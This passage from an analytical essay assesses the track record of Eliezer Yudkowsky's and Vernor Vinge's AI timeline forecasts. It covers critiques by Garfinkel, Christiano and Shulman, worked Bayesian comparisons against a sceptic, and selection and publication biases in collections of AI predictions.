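Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought the stakes were much higher. Work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases matters in only one future out of ten thousand if the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, but in more than half of futures if the chance is below 50%. A donor who accepted the first figure would therefore value this work several thousand times less. Ngo replied that the donor would be adopting only part of Yudkowsky's view, because Yudkowsky also believes that money can do very little about AI. He thought people should weigh whole worldviews instead of taking one number at a time.

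Shah's example shows that probabilities can matter enormously, and Ngo's reply shows that using one in isolation can mislead. But Ngo only assumed that Yudkowsky was twice as confident as he should be. To estimate that correction, someone would have to go through Yudkowsky's past forecasts, including the successes that Garfinkel left out.

In his reflections, Garfinkel accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that his central claim was "importantly under-supported", because he had listed Yudkowsky's errors without weighing them against his long experience and his role in developing the arguments. If he rewrote the essay, he would either defend the claim properly or present the essay only as some evidence about reliability. He might also drop one of the more disputable examples, about Yudkowsky's use of a theorem on rational choice. He stood by the nanotechnology example and his judgement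 that Yudkowsky has a substantial bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

### Why Yudkowsky rejected his own method

Yudkowsky's essay of 2021 is mainly an attack on people who date AI by comparing computers with brains or with evolution. Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
- how much people know about intelligence and algorithms
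- how much computing power they need to build an AI at each level of knowledge

Forecasters can graph only the available computing power. The power needed to build AI falls as knowledge grows, and at some point the rising available power will meet it. This lets forecasters predict that AI will arrive eventually, but not when. Yudkowsky compared forecasters who rely on the hardware curve to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

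An email from November 1996 shows that the objection applies directly to his own date of 2021. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, told a man whom *Fortune* had interviewed that human history would end in less than thirty years. He put the brain at 10^17 operations a second and current computers at 10^12, with a doubling every eighteen months. A factor of 100,000 is about 16.6 doublings, or 25 years, which puts hardware parity in late 2021. He dated the Singularity to 2025, after another three years of ever-shorter doublings. The email also weakens the case that 2021 originated years after the essay. The essay gave 2035 in 1998, but Yudkowsky was already using numbers that imply 2021 in November 1996, the month he first posted it.

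In the email, he measured only the hardware and assumed that an AI would need as much computing power as a brain. By January 2001 he had adopted an estimate a thousand to ten thousand times lower. With that estimate, the same calculation would have put parity between about 2002 and 2007 instead of in 2021.

Yudkowsky had lowered the estimate because neurons fire so slowly, which in 2001 he took as a reason to expect AI sooner. In 2021 he used the same fact to argue that the brain's computing power is a very poor guide to what an AI needs.

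Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had gone too far. In the comments on his essay, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. He concluded that hardware explains more of the progress and deserves the most attention from forecasters.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a test of this that compared Fritz, the chess program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern program. Modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less computing power than Fritz used, while modern hardware would have made a difference of far more than a thousandfold. But software matters much more if the goal is to reach the standard of 2015, which old programs can hardly do on any hardware. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy made a similar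 point when she asked whether any realistic amount of computing power would let the chatbots of the 1960s compete with GPT-3.

Christiano also said that Yudkowsky had misread Hans Moravec, whose forecast was Yudkowsky's first example of the mistake. According to Christiano, Moravec's date of 2010 was for a supercomputer as powerful as a brain, and Moravec expected AI to transform the world between 2010 and 2030. If Christiano is right, Yudkowsky treated Moravec's hardware date as a date for AI, much as people have done with Yudkowsky's own date of 2021.

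If Shulman is right, Yudkowsky's teenage method was better than he now thinks. The Singularity did not arrive in 2021 or 2025, but those dates were closer to the period when AI began to do advanced mathematics than 2008 or 2010 were. He forecast 2008 and 2010 later, when he knew more about AI and was relying more on his own ideas for building it. Anyone who credits him with a near miss for 2021 is crediting a calculation he has rejected. They should also count against him that his forecasts got worse as he trusted his own insight more.

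### The record after 2002

People also disagree about how well his later predictions have done. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team working in a basement, finding a few deep insights and producing an AI able to reprogram itself. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky was far too confident in this scenario, because recent progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had emphasized more. Garfinkel acknowledged that Hanson also made a poor call when he praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

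Yudkowsky thinks the debate showed that he hadn't gone far enough. He had argued that one general design could work in many fields without experts adjusting it for each, and systems such as AlphaGo and GPT-3 needed even less adjusting than he expected. Both men have a point, since Yudkowsky was right that general designs would win but wrong that a small team could build them cheaply.

The speed of the change is harder to judge. In the debate, Yudkowsky described a jump that would take weeks or hours instead of years or decades. In 2025 a former employee of his institute recalled that people there had expected AI to go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. AI has been useful for intellectual work for years without overpowering humanity. This counts against their expectation, although it does not rule out a sudden jump from a higher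 starting point.

Yudkowsky did better in a public disagreement with Christiano, who expected more gradual progress. In late 2021 they each estimated the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Two AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Supporters can fairly count this as a small win, since the result favours Yudkowsky's estimate over Christiano's by about two to one, but Yudkowsky hadn't said it was likely.

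In 2025 one participant in these arguments proposed using language models to grade old predictions by the institute's staff and by those who disagreed with them. After rereading part of the 2021 exchange, he thought Christiano came out mildly ahead, because Christiano had expected AI to attract more money and have larger effects before it matched humans. He found Yudkowsky hard to grade because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions. Yudkowsky learned this caution from his early dates, but it means he makes fewer forecasts that can fail, so there is less recent evidence to weigh against the old failures.

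### What he predicts now

Yudkowsky is still extremely confident that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Max Harms, a researcher at the institute, has defended the book against a critical review by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog.

The title gives a condition but no date, so the claim can't be proved wrong just because a year passes. The nanotechnology forecast combined a date with a conditional claim. The date was wrong, but whether the technology would have been as deadly as he feared is untested, because nobody has built it. His early record is therefore direct evidence of how well he predicts when a technology will arrive, but only indirect evidence of how well he predicts what would happen afterwards. It matters for the second kind of prediction mainly if, as Garfinkel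 thinks, the same overconfidence affects both.

Yudkowsky has become much more guarded about timing. In 2021 he called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", though he conceded that his behaviour implied a midpoint well before 2050. That was earlier than the midpoint in the report he was attacking, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra gave AI capable of transforming the world a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

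Yudkowsky has one dated commitment outstanding, a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI will end the world before 1 January 2030. Alexander describes the odds as 50–50 and adds that Yudkowsky did not mean them entirely seriously. Caplan paid in advance because Yudkowsky could not collect winnings after the end of the world.

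## How much can a few dates show about a forecaster?

Vinge attached no probabilities to his range of 2005–2030, and Yudkowsky attached none to the range he gave in 2002. Anyone judging how much a missed date counts against them has to assume some probabilities, and the result depends heavily on which ones.

### A worked example

These figures are illustrative, and neither man stated them. Suppose that when Vinge wrote that a date outside his range would surprise him, he meant it had a 20% chance. Split evenly, that would have given 10% to superhuman intelligence arriving before 2005 and 10% to it arriving after 2030 or never. The remaining 80%, spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, is about 3.1% per year.

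A forecast can only be judged against another one, so we can use a hypothetical sceptic who in 1993 gave the singularity a 0.5% chance of arriving in any given year. We compare the two forecasts by dividing the probability one gave to what actually happened by the probability the other gave it. A reader who trusted both equally at the start should now trust them in that ratio.

If no superhuman intelligence exists at the end of 2026, four of the 26 years in Vinge's range will remain. His forecast gave those four years 12.3% (four twenty-sixths of 80%) and later dates 10%, so it gave this outcome 22.3%. The sceptic assigned 0.5% to each of the 34 years up to then, or 17% in total, and so gave this outcome 83%. The evidence would favour the sceptic by only about 3.7 to 1. Someone who began with four times as much trust in Vinge's forecast as in the sceptic's would then be about evenly divided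 between them.

If the singularity arrived between 2027 and 2030, that would favour Vinge over the sceptic by about 6 to 1 (12.3% against 2%). If it had not arrived by the end of 2030, that would favour the sceptic by about 8 to 1 (81% against 10%). Both ratios cover the whole period since 1993, so they replace the ratio of 3.7 rather than being multiplied by it.

Yudkowsky's range of 2005 to 2020 has passed. Suppose he gave 80% to a singularity in that range and 10% to anything later, while a sceptic starting in 2002 gave it the same 0.5% a year. The sceptic would have put 9.5% on arrival by the end of 2020, so its non-arrival by then favours the sceptic by 90.5 to 10, or about 9 to 1.

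The table repeats the calculation for a reader who thinks "surprised" meant 5% in total, with 2.5% at each end.

| Forecast and outcome | "Surprised" means 20% | "Surprised" means 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, no arrival by the end of 2026 | 3.7 to 1 for the sceptic | 4.8 to 1 for the sceptic |
| Vinge, arrival in 2027–2030 | 6 to 1 for Vinge | 7 to 1 for Vinge |
| Vinge, no arrival by the end of 2030 | 8 to 1 for the sceptic | 32 to 1 for the sceptic |
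| Yudkowsky, no arrival by the end of 2020 | 9 to 1 for the sceptic | 36 to 1 for the sceptic |

The meaning of "surprised" hardly affects Vinge's score today, because his range has not ended. Once a range has ended, the meaning makes a fourfold difference, so a critic who wants Yudkowsky's miss to count heavily has to show that Yudkowsky was very confident in 2002. The sceptic's exact rate matters less. Even a sceptic who was certain that AI would never arrive would lead Vinge by only 4.5 to 1 now and 10 to 1 after 2030, and would be proved completely wrong if AI ever arrived.

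The meaning of "superhuman" can reverse the result. If the AI proofs of 2026 already qualify, the event arrived in a year to which Vinge gave 3.1% and the sceptic 0.5%, which favours Vinge by about 6 to 1. Yudkowsky's result would depend on how he spread his last 10%. If he spread it evenly over the twenty years after 2020, he gave each year 0.5%, the same as the sceptic, and the outcome would favour neither.

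A failed forecast is only weak evidence against a forecaster who was cautious, as an older example shows. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Vinge quoted this forecast in 1993, seven years before it failed. If Good meant 51%, he gave failure a 49% chance. A sceptic who put the chance of success at 0.5% a year from 1965 would have given failure 82%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by less than 2 to 1. If Good meant 90%, the ratio is about 8 to 1. Boys Who Cried AI marks Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky as equally wrong, which hides these differences.

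### Counting one mistake several times

The same website lists Yudkowsky twice, once for 2021 and once for the range he gave in 2001. Multiplying the ratios, so that two misses at 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, would be right only if the forecasts were independent. Yudkowsky's ranges of 2001 and 2002 both ended in 2020 and rested on the same ideas about how to build an AI, so they are closer to one forecast that he stated twice. AI Impacts dealt with this problem in a collection of AI forecasts by removing predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes.

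Different people's forecasts can also overlap in their reasoning. Vinge relied partly on Moravec's estimate of hardware parity, and Yudkowsky's date of 2021 came from a similar calculation. Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045 did too, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil chose the time when the computers produced in a year would have a billion times the power of all human brains, though AI Impacts found it unclear why that multiple should matter.

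In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec explain that even two errors in the same direction would move his date by only about seven years. That margin covers mistakes in the figures but not in the assumption that AI arrives at about the same time as the hardware. If that assumption is wrong, everyone who relied on it is wrong too. Counting Moravec, Vinge and Yudkowsky as three separate failures therefore counts much of the same error three times. If AI does arrive around 2030, that shouldn't count as three separate successes either.

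Yudkowsky's forecast for nanotechnology is better evidence of a habit, because it concerns a different technology. He gave a 95% range, which a well-calibrated forecaster misses one time in twenty. In the worked example, the chance that his Singularity range would pass without a Singularity was one in ten. If the two misses were independent, the chance of both would be 1/20 × 1/10, or one in 200. But Yudkowsky gave fast progress in nanotechnology as a reason to expect the Singularity sooner, so the errors are connected, and the chance of both is between one in 200 and one in twenty.

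### Predictions that nobody collects

Boys Who Cried AI has 34 entries. Its compiler has closed 20 and judged them all wrong. The list includes only predictions that AI will do something, not sceptics' predictions that it won't. Such a list can't show how often people who expect rapid progress are mistaken.

For example, the compiler's entry for Kurzweil quotes one failed forecast for 2019 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) asked volunteers to grade predictions from the same book and found them surprisingly good, although Kurzweil's own grading of them was very inaccurate. The blog post *futurist predictions* avoids hand-picking forecasters by taking them from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, but that list still includes only famous people.

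Even a neutral compiler will tend to find early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a bet between Kurzweil, who said a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Mitchell Kapor, who said none would. A machine passes the test if judges can't tell its conversation from a person's. The original collectors recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction and ignored Kapor's. Early dates are also more likely to be published. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others may have no reason to. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, which collect people's answers whatever their views, and very roughly estimated that such effects make the median date less than a decade earlier.

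Choice of career may have a larger effect. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) expected it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. People who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it, though they may also know more. Yudkowsky, who co-founded an institute to build such an AI, is an extreme case of this selection.

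The sceptic in the worked example is imaginary because real sceptics seldom state a chance for each year. Someone who says only that superhuman AI is far away can't be wrong on any particular date, so a record without errors shows very little. Cautious people who do give numbers also make mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022, including superforecasters with proven records in other fields. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the superforecasters did about as well overall as the subject experts. But the institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Language models scored much higher than both groups expected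 on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

### Dates and dangers

The chance that superhuman AI kills everyone by some year is the chance that it arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it arrives. Suppose two people in 2002 both thought superhuman AI was 90% likely to cause extinction if it arrived, but one gave it an 80% chance of arriving by 2020 and the other gave it 10%. By 2021 the first person had clearly done worse on timing, but the 90% estimate they shared had not been tested.

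The same applies to a date that comes true. Vinge thought the era after the Singularity could be "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility. If superhuman intelligence arrives in 2029, he will have been right about the timing, but that won't be evidence that he was right to worry.

The two chances are partly linked, since later arrival leaves more time to make AI safe. The same picture of AI can also support both the date and the danger. Yudkowsky based his early dates on the assumption that a small team could build an AI that would then rapidly improve itself. Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that a very sudden jump in ability was also a central premise of the classic case for AI risk. To the extent that the dates failed because this picture was wrong, their failure weakens the classic case, but not arguments that would still work if AI improved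 gradually.

### How the two men compare with other forecasters

The best-known attempt to study AI forecasts as a group began at Yudkowsky's institute. Two of its researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature since 1950, of which 95 included a date. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) converted each dated prediction into a single year for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong took the midpoint of any range, rounded down. When a prediction covered only superhuman AI, he used its date unchanged.

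By this rule, Vinge's forecast becomes 2017, a year he never named, and looks like a failure from 2018. The range Yudkowsky gave in 2002 becomes 2012. A single year makes forecasts easy to compare, but it leaves out the width of the range, which determined most of the results in the worked example.

Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 predictions they counted as expert (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). Gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that current forecasts probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding about experts.

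That finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the public data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were therefore in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

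Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. Among researchers on artificial general intelligence, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. So the clustering remained, but mostly among artificial general intelligence researchers and futurists. Vinge's midpoint was 24 years ahead, near the top of this range, and Yudkowsky's was 10, at the bottom.

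AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions, which is that short forecasts fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 people made equal numbers of predictions for ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. If AI still hasn't arrived at the end of 2010, half of the failures are ten-year predictions and only a sixth are thirty-year ones. Judging by the failures alone would make the whole group seem to have expected AI sooner than it did.

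AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found that forecasters in both periods expected AI about equally far in the future. This is weak evidence that forecasters weren't learning much from events, because someone who gives AI a steady 3% chance of arriving each year will always put the date by which it's 50% likely about 23 years away, and may be right to do so.

Six predictions from before 1980 all put AI less than 30 years away, the overall median. Yet in an early survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie, 63 respondents gave a median of 50 years. The bold public statements of that period were apparently a poor guide to what most researchers believed.

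### Dating the Singularity by one's own lifespan

Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, suggested in 2007 that forecasters put the Singularity just before their own expected death, so they can live to benefit from it. His *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium, named the idea after Pattie Maes, an MIT researcher, and the journalist Joel Garreau. In a 1993 talk, Maes compared the dates people gave for copying minds into computers with the years they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, "the years matched up for each of them", but Maes didn't keep the data.

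Kelly made a new list and found that in half the cases the forecaster expected the Singularity within their own lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100. This pattern is much weaker than the one Maes described.

Kelly listed Yudkowsky under 2005. Readers objected that this was the low end of a range ending in 2020, and that Kelly had also reduced other people's broad estimates to single years. Yudkowsky doesn't fit the hypothesis even with the full range, since he would turn 26 in 2005 and 41 in 2020. Vinge fits it better because he would turn 70 in 2014, close to the middle of his range, but the hardware trends he cited explain the date equally well.

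Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they collected. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In AI Impacts' edited data, people's age had almost no correlation (−0.017) with how far away they thought AI was, whereas the hypothesis implies that older people expect it much sooner. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* cautions that these data are about human-level AI, and that a wish to escape death would more plausibly affect forecasts of the Singularity or of copying minds. Kelly's original claim is therefore still largely untested.
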